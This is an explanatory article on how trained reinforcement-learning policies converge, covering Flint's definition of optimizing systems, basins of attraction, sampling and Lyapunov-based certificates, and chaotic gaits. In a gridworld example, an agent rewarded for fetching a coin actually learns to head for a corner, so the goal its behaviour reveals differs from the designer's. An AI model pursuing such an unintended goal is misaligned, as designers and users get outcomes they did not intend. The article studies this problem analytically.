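# What trained reinforcement-learning policies converge on: recovery from disturbances and the goals their behaviour reveals

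## A policy and its environment as one system

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number rating the result. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase its total reward. The resulting function from what the program observes to what it does next is called a policy. Engineers have trained policies to walk on four legs, turn objects in a robot hand, navigate mazes and play board games.

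A trained policy often reaches the same few outcomes from many different starting points. A walking robot that is pushed may stagger and then resume its old gait. A maze agent that starts in an unfamiliar spot may still finish in the usual corner. The recovery depends on the policy and its surroundings together, because each action affects the situation the policy responds to next. Control engineers have long studied such feedback loops. AI safety researchers also care about them because the outcome a policy keeps returning to may not be the one its designers wanted.

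### The closed loop

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. For a robot, it includes the position and speed of every joint; for chess, it includes the board and whose turn it is. At each time step, the agent (the program that acts) takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function written by the designer outputs a number, the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to a success, a failure or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high average return over the starting states and conditions in the training episodes.

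Write f for the dynamics of the environment, the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action, and π for the policy. If the agent observes the whole state, its action at time t is π(s(t)), and so

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t))).

Once training has fixed π, the next state depends only on the current state s(t), through the rule F(s) = f(s, π(s)). The policy and environment together form a closed loop, and all its later states come from applying F repeatedly. This loop is a dynamical system, like a pendulum or an orbiting planet, so the standard concepts apply. A target set is a small set of states that the loop tends towards and then stays in. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the loop gets there.

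Chance changes the form a little. The policy may pick its actions at random, with probability π(a|s) for action a in state s, and the environment may respond at random, with probability P(s′|s, a) for next state s′. The closed loop then has transition probabilities

P_π(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s, a),

and convergence becomes a matter of how probably the system reaches the target set and how much of its time it spends there. A policy with memory fits too, provided that the state includes the contents of the memory.

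The reward appears in neither equation. It shapes π during training, and after that the loop runs without it.

### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) carefully sets out the idea of treating an agent and its environment as one system and judging that system by where it ends up. Flint wanted a definition of optimization that would cover both a computer solving an equation and a crew building a house. He was inspired by *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey of the problems that theories of rational agents face when the agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Flint responded by no longer trying to pick out the part of a system that does the optimizing.

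An optimizing system, on his definition, meets three conditions:

- It tends to evolve towards some member of a target set.
- It does so from anywhere in a basin of attraction that is larger than the target set.
- It goes on doing so, towards the same target set, despite perturbations along the way.

The house-building crew qualifies because if someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back in the morning. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it follows a new orbit after a nudge. A capped bottle of water fails for a different reason. The water stays where it was, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

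Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program runs, the next steps correct it. Flint says this works from every starting number the computer can represent, but the code he prints has a smaller basin. With its step size of 0.001, the program goes to minus the square root of two if it starts at −1, stops immediately at 0, overshoots from 20 and also ends at the negative root, and diverges from 30. The basin depends on the whole loop, including the step size, and finding it takes some checking even for a few lines of code.

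He also proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems.

**Robustness** is how many dimensions of the system one can disturb, and how far along each, without changing the states it tends toward. A self-driving car, for example, may recover from being moved to a different position on the road but fail if someone alters its computer's memory.

**Duality** is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly into these parts, but a tree doesn't, even though it grows towards full size from many starting shapes and regrows lost branches.

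**Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target set without making it any less of an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells will send the vase to another place, but no comparable change will make a ball roll to a new spot in its valley. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over obstacles also makes that system more robust.

A trained policy in its environment usually scores high on duality, because the policy is stored as numbers in a file, separate from the world it acts on. It also usually scores high on retargetability, because changing those numbers can change the outcome. Robustness is the measure that varies most from one policy to the next, and it has to be determined by experiment.

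### A worked example

An agent moves around an open room of 5×5 cells, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Its policy is a table that gives one action for each cell, "right" in columns 1 to 4 and "up" in column 5. The agent therefore moves right until it reaches the wall, then up.

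From column x and row y, the agent takes (5 − x) + (5 − y) steps to reach the top-right corner. That number falls by one at every step until it is zero, so all 25 starts end in the corner, after at most 8 steps and 4 on average. In the corner the policy outputs "up", the wall blocks the move, and the agent stays. The target set is that one cell, and its basin is the whole room. Shoving the agent to another cell is equivalent to starting it there, so it still ends in the corner.

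Other changes do alter it:

| Change | Starts that end in the top-right corner |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| One shove, at any moment, to any cell | 25 |
| A barrier on the right-hand side of the centre cell | 22 |
| A barrier just below the top-right corner | 5 |
| The table entry in the middle of column 5 changed from "up" to "right" | 10 |
| Every "up" in the table changed to "down" | 0 (all 25 end in the bottom-right corner) |

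The loop is as robust as possible to changes of position but quite fragile to changes of layout. The last row shows retargeting, where altering five entries makes the system converge just as reliably on a different corner. The row above it shows a failed attempt at retargeting, which leaves the room with two target cells, with 15 starts leading to one and 10 to the other.

In a stochastic version, the floor is slippery, and on one step in ten the agent slides one cell to the left whatever the policy chose. It still reaches the top row, since nothing moves it down, but it no longer stays in the corner. In the long run it spends 8/9 of its time (about 89%) in the corner, and nearly 99% in either the corner or the cell next to it.

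If the centre cell contains a coin, the agent touches it only when it starts in that cell or one of the two cells to its left. From the other 22 of the 25 starting cells, it walks to the corner without touching the coin.

### Why the target set comes from behaviour

Suppose the designer of this room wanted the agent to fetch the coin, rewarded it for touching the coin, and happened to leave the coin in the top-right corner throughout training. The policy in the table would then earn the full reward from every start. If the coin is then tried in all 25 places, with all 25 starts for each, the agent reaches the corner in all 625 runs but touches the coin in only 125. This shows that the agent is not after coins, although the reward function alone would suggest that it is.

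The reward function is a poor guide here because many reward functions fit the same policy. A reward for reaching the coin fits as long as the coin stays in the corner, and so does a reward for reaching the corner. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy equally good. Training can also stop short of the best policy, and then the reward function describes something the loop doesn't do. The target set has neither problem, because it is a property of F and anyone who can run the loop from enough starting points can look for it.

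Starting from enough places matters because, for any single course of events, one could claim that its exact outcome was the target all along. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page on the search for a formal definition, raises this problem and says a good definition has to rule such claims out. Flint's does so by requiring many starts. A single run from the left of the centre cell touches the coin and ends in the corner, so either could be the target. Twenty-five runs remove that ambiguity, but they show only what the loop converges on. In the discussion under his essay, Flint agreed that a view purely from outside has very little to offer on the subject of intentions.

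One could instead define an optimizer by what goes on inside it. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the same question, proposes splitting the notion in two. Roughly, "selection" means searching through candidate solutions, and "control" means steering a single course of events. If the definition requires search, the agent in the room is not an optimizer, because its policy is a table of 25 entries and does no searching. That may well be the right conclusion for someone who wants to know how a policy works inside, but the lack of search makes no difference when predicting where the agent will be in ten steps or after a shove.

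### Two objections

In a long review posted under Flint's essay, the reviewer accepts the approach but finds the definition less new than it looks. The reviewer points out that an optimizing system is what dynamical systems theory calls a system with an attractor, as Flint himself says. The reviewer also criticizes the definition for leaving out learning. Two of the other criticisms directly concern the closed loop.

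According to the reviewer, the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a push will converge by definition, and the definition doesn't guarantee convergence from outside the basin. This is correct for single pushes, and in the room example the second row of the table follows from the first. It needs a small qualification for repeated pushes. If someone returned the agent to the bottom-left cell after every step, it would never reach the corner, even though each push leaves it inside the basin.

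The objection doesn't apply to changes in the dynamics. A barrier leaves the agent where it is but replaces f with a different rule, and the basin under the old rule doesn't determine the basin under the new one. The agent in the third row of the table can get permanently stuck in a cell that was in the basin before the barrier appeared. For changes like this, the perturbation clause adds a further requirement.

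Making the barrier part of the state restores the redundancy. The room has 40 places where a barrier could stand between two neighbouring cells, so with at most one barrier there are 41 layouts and 25 × 41 = 1,025 combined states. The agent reaches the corner from 925 of them. Adding a barrier is now a push like any other, from one combined state to another, and the agent recovers exactly when the new state is among the 925. But somebody has to decide in advance which changes the state includes. For a robot, these might include a worn joint or a new load on its back, and nobody can list every such change.

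Commenters raised other problems with this choice. One relayed a colleague's remark that the verdict can depend on where the line is drawn between system and perturbation. If a satellite's thrusters are part of the system, atmospheric drag is the perturbation, and the satellite returns to its orbit. If the target is a heap of scrap on the ground, drag is part of the system and the thrusters are the perturbation. Another commenter, in the discussion under *The ground of optimization*, observed that one can enlarge the basin by adding dummy variables that reset to zero at every step. Adding a ten-valued register of this kind to the agent in the room shrinks the target set from 1 state in 25 to 1 in 250 without changing the agent's behaviour. Basin sizes can therefore be compared only between loops described in the same variables.

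The other complaint is that a target set doesn't allow degrees. A state is either in the set or not, whereas a utility function gives each state a number for how good it is. Commenters had raised the same point earlier. One gave the example of someone whose goal is to travel as fast as possible. This person has no target state, because at any speed they will try to go faster.

Flint granted that his definition can't handle systems that keep moving in some direction without a destination. But he worried that if a system only had to keep climbing some ranking of states, everything would count as an optimizer, because one can make up such a ranking for any system. The commenter answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Once the rock is taken out, nothing further happens, so the only ranking that fits is the trivial one that ranks all states equally. Flint accepted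 this and was leaning towards thinking that a version with rankings was possible. It would need a measure of how tightly the system's course is constrained, which would give zero for the rock and very little for a ranking by entropy, since every closed physical system climbs that ranking. He asked whether anyone knew of such a measure.

For trained policies the loss seems smaller than the objection suggests. A runner with limited strength has a top speed, and at that speed its velocity and the rhythm of its joints settle into a small set, even though its position never does. The reviewer notes that attractors that constrain some variables and leave others free are standard. One can also use several target sets, each inside the next, as another commenter partly suggested: the corner alone, then the corner and its neighbours, then everything within two steps. On the slippery floor the first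 two give 89% and nearly 99%, which is a rough grading that doesn't use the designer's reward. The nested sets don't give a reason to measure distance from the corner rather than from the coin, so that reason has to come from watching where the agent goes.

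## Estimating the basin of attraction of a trained controller

Finding the basin of the agent in the room took 25 runs, one for each cell. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so engineers cannot test every start. They can test a sample of starts and report the share that converge, or prove mathematically that every start in some region converges. Control engineers usually call the basin the "region of attraction" and a policy that runs a machine a "controller".

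### Sampling starts

Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out the sampling procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over starting states, such as a uniform one over a box, and draw N independent starts from it.
2. Simulate the closed loop from each start until it is clear whether and where it converges.
3. Count the number M of runs that converged to the target set.
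4. Report the share M/N.

Simulations cannot run forever, so the second step needs a time limit and a test for whether each run succeeded.

If the true share is S, each run is like a coin toss that lands heads with probability S. The standard error of the estimate from N starts is therefore √(S(1 − S)/N), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. With 5,000 starts, that is at most 1.4 percentage points each way, regardless of the number of state variables.

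### A pendulum on a cart

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, sampled the basins of controllers for the classic problem of balancing a pole hinged to a motorized cart. The pole falls unless the cart keeps moving to stay beneath it. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The policy is a small neural network with hidden layers of 36 and 10 units. It outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution from which the program draws the motor voltage.

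They trained it with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more probable the more reward follows them. The reward was 1 for each 0.01-second step in which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre of its track and the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. Every episode began with all four variables between −0.08 and 0.08, and training ended once the policy could balance the pole for 19.5 seconds.

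Xu and Tran did this with two models of the cart. The detailed model includes friction and the rotational energy of the moving parts. The linear model omits both and replaces the equations of motion with a straight-line approximation that is accurate only when the pole is near upright. The difference seemed minor in ordinary simulated runs, where the controller trained on the linear model balanced the pole in both models along much the same trajectories.

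The basins differed much more. Xu and Tran sampled starting states with the cart up to 0.2 metres from the centre, the pole up to 0.2 radians from upright, and velocities of up to 10 metres per second for the cart and 10 radians per second for the pole. They ran each loop for 40 seconds. They counted a run as stable if the pole stayed within 0.05 radians of upright throughout the last second and the cart never moved more than 0.2 metres from the centre during the run.

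| Trained on | Tested on | Stable starts, of 80,979 | Share | 95% interval for independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 26,583 | 32.8% | 32.5–33.2% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 16,318 | 20.2% | 19.9–20.4% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 46,178 | 57.0% | 56.7–57.4% |

The top two rows use the same policy π with different dynamics f, and switching to the more accurate dynamics reduces the number of stable starts by 39%. The bottom two rows use the same f with different policies. On the detailed model, the policy trained on that model has 2.8 times as many stable starts as the policy trained on the linear one.

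The narrow intervals assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, and these starts weren't drawn that way. Xu and Tran began with 5,000 uniform draws from the box and judged them too few. They then drew more starts from growing neighbourhoods around those that had already worked, to find the outer edge of the basin. The 80,979 starts are therefore crowded around earlier successes and sparse near upright. The share of the whole box that converges is probably well below 57%, and the binomial interval doesn't measure that error. Their wording could even mean that every one of the 80,979 starts succeeded in at least one of the three loops, which is possible because the three counts add up to 89,079. The comparison between rows is more reliable because all three loops ran from the same starts, although it could still favour whichever loop supplied most of the early successes.

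Xu and Tran also tried both controllers on a physical cart, recording five runs with each. The controller trained on the linear model failed three times without anyone touching the pole. The pole fell within 5 seconds in one run, the cart left the track after about 4 seconds in another, and in the third the pole stayed balanced for almost 30 seconds before the cart drifted off the end. In the other two runs, the pole stayed up for more than 40 seconds while the cart shook rapidly back and forth. After a sensitivity analysis, Xu and Tran suspected that the missing cart friction was the cause.

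The controller trained on the detailed model steadied the pole and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees (0.24 radians), which is further than the pole could tilt in training before the episode ended. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from counterclockwise ones. Five runs are very few (even five successes in five give a 95% interval for the success rate that extends down to 48%), but the physical results agree with the order of the basin estimates. The failures would have been hard to predict from the ordinary simulated runs.

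### What the share depends on

A reported share means little unless the sampling box is also reported. At 10 metres per second, the cart crosses the permitted 0.4 metres of track in four control steps, so starts near that speed, at the edge of the box, almost certainly fail whatever the controller does. The box also has about 98,000 times the volume of the box used for training starts, so a controller that balanced the pole from every training start and nowhere else would score 0.001%. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) describes one remedy, which is to sample only states that the system can reach in practice.

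Run length can bias the share in either direction. The physical run that failed after almost 30 seconds would have passed a 20-second test that only required the pole to be up and the cart to be on the track. A short run can also miss slow convergence. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports on 10,000 starts of a mathematical model of nerve cells, each run for 20,000 steps. The study classified a start as chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, was positive. Many of the starts classified as chaotic would have reached the non-chaotic attractor in a longer run.

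The estimate also depends on the success test. Xu and Tran's test puts no limit on the cart's velocity, so a cart still drifting slowly at 40 seconds can pass. A start counts as a failure if the cart strays to 0.21 metres, even if it then settles perfectly. This position limit concerns safety along the way more than convergence. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015) proposes a separate measure of such safety, the share of starts from which a system stays within acceptable bounds.

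The share of the box that the basin fills depends on the number of dimensions. If the basin is half as wide as the box in every variable, it fills 1/16 of the box with four variables and 1/4,096 with twelve. The absolute error of the estimate stays small, but it is large relative to such a small share. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the share takes about 1,500 starts with four variables and about 410,000 with twelve.

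### Basin stability

Peter Menck and colleagues made a measure out of this kind of share in 2013, in a *Nature Physics* paper entitled *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*. The basin stability of an attractor A is the probability that a start drawn from a distribution μ lies in its basin B(A):

S_B(A) = μ(B(A)).

The distribution is meant to reflect which perturbations are likely. Basin stability is then the probability that the system returns to the attractor after a random perturbation drawn from it. For the cart, that would mean replacing the box with an estimate of the taps and bumps the cart will receive. Linear stability analysis, the older approach in the title, covers only perturbations so small that the response is proportional to them.

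Researchers have also used the measure outside robotics. For power grids, *Ambient Forcing* (2022) describes a version that disturbs the variables of one node while the rest of the grid stays at its operating point. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of climate tipping points, warns that the share equals the basin's volume only if the starts cover the space well and uniformly, which Xu and Tran's starts do not. The 2016 work on parameter mismatch draws some of the system's parameters at random along with the starting state. This treats a change in the dynamics as one more coordinate of the start, much like counting the barrier as part of the state in the room example.

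Some basins are so tangled that rounding errors can send a simulated run to the wrong attractor. Schultz and colleagues tested whether this makes estimates of basin size unreliable. They simulated a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries, repeating the same starts at different numerical precisions. Individual runs ended at different attractors, but the share reaching each attractor, estimated from 1,000 starts, mostly stayed within one standard error, evidently because the errors cancelled. The errors did not cancel for a mathematical map in which every neighbourhood of a point in one basin contains pieces of the others, and the estimates varied by up to 50% with the precision. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating any estimate at a lower precision and trusting it if the change is smaller than the sampling error.

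### Proof with a Lyapunov function

However many starts succeed, there are untested states between them. A Lyapunov function, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, can cover a whole region at once. It gives every state x a number V(x) that meets three conditions:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else in the region.
- V falls along every trajectory in the region. For a loop that moves in steps, this means V(F(x)) < V(x) at every state except the target.

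The room already has one, the number of steps to the top-right corner, V = (5 − x) + (5 − y).

With a barrier on the right side of the centre cell, V no longer falls everywhere. An agent in the centre cell stays there, at V = 4. Some other cells are outside the basin too, even though V falls at them. From the left end of the middle row, V falls from 6 to 5 to 4, and then the agent is stuck. A safe estimate of the basin requires a sublevel set, the set of all states with V at or below some level c, in which V falls everywhere except at the target. Here the highest usable level is 3. An agent that starts with V at 3 or less can't reach the centre cell, because V would have to rise to 4, so it has to reach the corner.

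*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) explains how the same reasoning works for continuous states. If a closed and bounded sublevel set of V lies inside the region where V falls, no trajectory can leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. V then keeps falling until the state reaches the target. The sublevel set is therefore an inner estimate of the basin, meaning that all of it belongs to the basin but the basin may be larger. In the room, the sublevel set contains 10 cells, and the true basin with the barrier in place contains 22.

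A better choice of V can close this gap. The number of steps the agent actually needs to reach the corner is finite for the 22 cells in the basin and infinite for the other three, so it marks the basin exactly. Zubov's theorem describes an equivalent for continuous systems. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains a common version, in which V(x) is the squared distance from the target added up over the whole future trajectory from x. This V is finite inside the basin and grows without limit towards the edge. It usually has no formula, and computing it on a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so researchers train neural networks to approximate functions of this kind.

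### Training and checking a neural certificate

In control theory, a function that proves a property of a system is a certificate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train one network as the controller and another as V, using a known model of the system. The training loss for the decrease condition is

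max(0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero at a state where V falls by at least the margin δ and positive elsewhere. The best of their network designs make V zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, so training only has to deal with the decrease.

Training both networks from random weights often fails. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller calculated from a linear approximation of the system. They then fit V to that controller, and finally train the two together. During the last two phases, the algorithm uses gradients to search for states where V rises and adds any it finds to the training data as counterexamples.

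A loss of zero on every training state doesn't prove that V falls everywhere, because V could rise between those states. The verification step divides the region into cells and uses an optimization program to compute an upper bound on V(F(x)) − V(x) over all the states in each cell. The program can represent the networks exactly because each unit is either on or off, which one binary variable can encode, and it encloses the dynamics between linear bounds. If the bound on V(F(x)) − V(x) is negative, V falls throughout the cell. Otherwise, V may rise somewhere in the cell, or the bound may be too loose.

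Even if every cell passes, one step could still take the system out of the checked region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore take a larger region that contains every possible next state and find the lowest value of V in the part outside the checked region. They certify only states with V below that value, because V would have to increase for a trajectory from such a state to leave the checked region.

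Very close to the target, V falls by amounts too small for a solver to distinguish from zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check, so they can guarantee that the system gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges to it. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos check this neighbourhood separately. They add a quadratic term to V and use bounds on the dynamics to choose a term that ensures V falls near the target.

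### How far sampling and proof reach

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for nine problems with 2 to 12 state variables. They used the strongest check that still worked on each:

| System | State variables | Volume of the estimated basin | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, larger torque limit | 2 | 2,947 | Proof, in 3.6 seconds |
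| Pole on a cart | 4 | 306 | Proof, in 21 hours |
| Quadrotor drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 6.6 million | Search for counterexamples, which found none |
| Quadrotor drone in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | Over a million sampled runs, all of which converged |

The volumes are averages over five training runs and aren't comparable between rows, because the variables have different units. For the pole on a cart, the volume is more than 330 times that of the best earlier method. For the drone in a plane, Li and colleagues proved that trajectories can't leave a certain sublevel set, which took 58 hours, but they couldn't prove convergence. For the drone in three dimensions, longer searches often found states where V didn't decrease, even though every sampled run converged.

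A failed proof is therefore weak evidence against a controller. In another experiment, Li and colleagues stopped training the cart-pole controllers before the stage that removes counterexamples. All of the resulting controllers passed the test with sampled runs, but none passed the formal check, because V wasn't yet a valid certificate.

A valid certificate can also cover very little of the basin. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026) studies hand-designed controllers that make a vehicle follow a path. It combines a formally verified inner region with a learned outer region tested only on samples. For a unicycle-like vehicle with four state variables, the verified region covered 6.4% of the simulated basin on a circular path and 1.1% on a wavy one. Adding the outer region raised coverage to 72.0%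 and 83.4%. For a six-variable quadrotor, the verified region covered almost none of the basin, and the two regions together covered 19.1%. The outer regions still seem reliable, because in each case a million new samples revealed one wrongly included starting state in the combined estimates from four training runs.

Proofs currently reach only four to twelve state variables, depending on the problem. According to Malik and colleagues, neural Lyapunov functions with exact verification reach six to twelve. Li and colleagues got full proofs of convergence only up to four, partly because they treat time as continuous, which requires the verifier to bound products of the slope of the Lyapunov function V and the system's velocity, and its bounds on products are loose. In *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, Liu (2026) still describes high-dimensional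 systems as a challenge for current solvers. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has 36 state variables, counting the position, orientation and motion of its body. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts would give 10,000 cells for the pole on a cart and 10³⁶ for the robot.

Sampling has no such barrier, since it needs only a simulator and its error formula doesn't depend on dimension. But the million successful runs of the 12-variable drone show only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3 in a million starts from the distribution Li and colleagues sampled would fail. A smaller region of failure could still exist, and a deliberate search for bad starts or worst-case disturbances might find one that random sampling missed.

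A proof excludes such regions, but only for the model it uses. Someone could in principle have certified a basin for the first pendulum loop, which was trained and tested on the linear model, and the physical cart could still have run off its track. A certificate can allow for some error in the model if it covers what Wang and colleagues call the robust region of attraction, the set of starts that converge under every disturbance within a stated bound. Their networks approximate this region but don't provide a proof, and the engineer still has to choose a bound large enough to include whatever the model leaves out, such as the cart's friction.

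## Fixed points, gait cycles and chaotic motion

The Lyapunov functions in the previous section prove that a loop comes to rest at one state. That suits a balanced pole, but a walking robot at rest has stopped walking. In continuous control, a target set can take several forms:

- A fixed point is a state s* that the loop leaves unchanged, so that F(s*) = s*. A pole balanced above a motionless cart is an example.
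- A limit cycle is a closed orbit that the loop goes round again and again, and a stable one attracts nearby trajectories. A steady gait is a limit cycle if one ignores how far the robot has travelled.
- A chaotic attractor is a bounded region that draws trajectories in. Inside it they never settle or repeat, and neighbouring trajectories keep separating.

### Converging to an orbit without converging to a path

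A loop can converge to an orbit without converging to a particular timing along it. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (2024), illustrate this with the Van der Pol oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a spring that gains energy near the centre and loses energy further out. Almost every start leads to the same orbit, but two copies with different starts may stay out of phase forever. The gap between them at each moment, |x(t) − x*(t)|, then never shrinks to zero. Tedrake therefore measures the distance to the nearest point on the orbit, min_τ |x(t) − x*(τ)|, which does shrink to zero.

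In the same way, a shove can leave a walking robot half a stride behind for the rest of the run. Its path has changed, but it still has the same gait.

An environment can also have several cycles even without a controller. Wang, Turner and Mann (2020), in *Constrained Attractor Selection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated one example, a rhythmically forced oscillator that settles into either a small or a large oscillation. Their policies learned to push it from one basin of attraction into the other, where it settled into the new cycle without further control.

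### Testing a gait once per stride

The standard test of a gait uses a Poincaré return map. The engineer picks an event that happens once per stride, such as the left foot landing, and records the state x_k each time. The map P takes each recorded state to the next, x_{k+1} = P(x_k). If the gait repeats exactly, the recorded state is the same every stride, so it is a fixed point of P.

Near that fixed point, a small deviation ξ changes from one stride to the next approximately as ξ_{k+1} = Aξ_k. The eigenvalues of the matrix A are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks deviations in particular directions (complex eigenvalues also rotate them). *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a four-legged robot's gait is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below one.

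Tedrake's notes include a case simple enough to work out by hand, a wheel with spokes but no rim that rolls down a slope. If ω_n is its speed of rotation just after a spoke lands, then

ω_{n+1} = cos(2α) √(ω_n² + 4(g/l) sin α sin γ),

where α is half the angle between spokes, l is their length, γ is the slope and g is gravity. The term added under the root is the energy gained by moving downhill, and the factor cos(2α) is the loss when the next spoke hits the ground. With eight spokes one metre long and a slope of 5 degrees, this simplifies to ω²_{n+1} = (ω²_n + 1.31)/2. The fixed point is 1.14 radians per second, and any error in the squared speed halves at each step. A wheel that starts at 2 radians per second slows to 1.63, 1.41, 1.28 and then 1.22. If it starts downhill at less than 0.95, it can't get over the next spoke, so it rocks back and forth until it stands still. The wheel therefore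 has two target sets, rolling and standing.

Tedrake, Zhang and Seung applied the test to a real two-legged robot in *Learning to Walk in 20 Minutes*. The robot was 44 centimetres tall and had motors only in its ankles. Its mechanical design let it waddle down a ramp unpowered, but it soon came to rest on a flat floor. The learning algorithm penalized the squared distance between the robot's state at each left footfall and the corresponding state in the downhill gait. Before learning, the return map for walking in place had a single fixed point, at a sideways rolling speed of zero. After 1,000 steps, its only fixed point was at 1.0 radian per second, with an eigenvalue of about 0.5. Apart from rare falls, the robot reached this new fixed point from every start in the tested range, so learning had changed the target set from standing to walking.

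For the full walking motion, Tedrake and his co-authors estimated the eigenvalues from repeated trials. The last column below assumes that the largest eigenvalue dominates:

| Controller | Ground | Trials | Largest eigenvalue (magnitude) | Strides to reduce a deviation to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slope | 63 | 0.88 | 18 |
| Hand-designed, fixed rhythm | Flat | 89 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Hand-designed, with feedback | Flat | 58 | 0.78 | 9 |
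| Learned | Flat | 42 | 0.74 | 8 |

The learned controller recovers fastest, but its lead over the hand-designed ones is small and the estimates come without error bars.

The reward in that experiment explicitly favoured one cycle. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2018), a learned policy for the two-legged robot RABBIT also produced a limit cycle, but it worked on top of a conventional control method designed to produce stable cycles. Without such help, a policy may not produce a cycle. In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019), Talele and Byl trained a simulated two-legged walker with a reward for forward speed and a small penalty for effort. They recorded its state at 250 consecutive left footfalls, with no pushes. The states never settled on a point or a repeating sequence, but they stayed within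 a bounded region and the walker didn't fall. They called the gait chaotic based on plots.

### Lyapunov exponents

Lyapunov exponents put a number on this. Start two copies of a loop at almost the same state, s(0) and ŝ(0). The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which they separate,

λ₁ = lim (1/t) ln(|s(t) − ŝ(t)| / |s(0) − ŝ(0)|),

as the initial gap shrinks to zero and the time t grows without limit. The gap grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λ₁t).

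A system with N state variables has N exponents. A tiny ball of starting states becomes an ellipsoid as the loop runs, and each exponent is the growth rate of one of its axes. Their sum is the growth rate of its volume. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify motion by two signs:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby trajectories merge |
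| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby trajectories separate but remain in a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby trajectories separate and volumes grow |

The signs alone don't guarantee the bounded region in the middle row. A pendulum with friction, balanced exactly upright, has a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, but it isn't chaotic. Calling motion chaotic also requires evidence that the trajectories stay bounded. In continuous time, a stable limit cycle has a largest exponent of zero because a nudge along the orbit neither grows nor fades, so it falls between the first two rows.

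### Measuring trained policies

Young and Pugeault computed the exponents for policies trained on seven simulated tasks. Three are simple, with four state variables each: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four have 18 state variables each. In three of them, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and in the fourth, a two-legged "cheetah" has to run.

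They trained each of three learning algorithms on every task with three random seeds. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn to estimate the return of each action from recorded experience. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on trajectories that the model predicts.

For each trained policy, Young and Pugeault took 20 starting states and perturbed each state variable in turn by 10⁻⁴. They followed the perturbations for 1,000 steps. Every 10 steps, they recorded the growth, reset the perturbations to their original size and made them perpendicular again so that they wouldn't all line up with the fastest-growing direction. The Lyapunov exponents are the average logarithmic growth rates.

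SAC and TD3 were stable on the three simple tasks. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on them, with largest exponents between 0.015 and 0.033 per step. All three algorithms were chaotic on the walker and cheetah tasks. With no action, the largest exponent was zero in every environment, so the chaos came from the policies' actions. The difference between algorithms is harder to interpret because Dreamer V3 trained for one million environment steps and the other two for five million.

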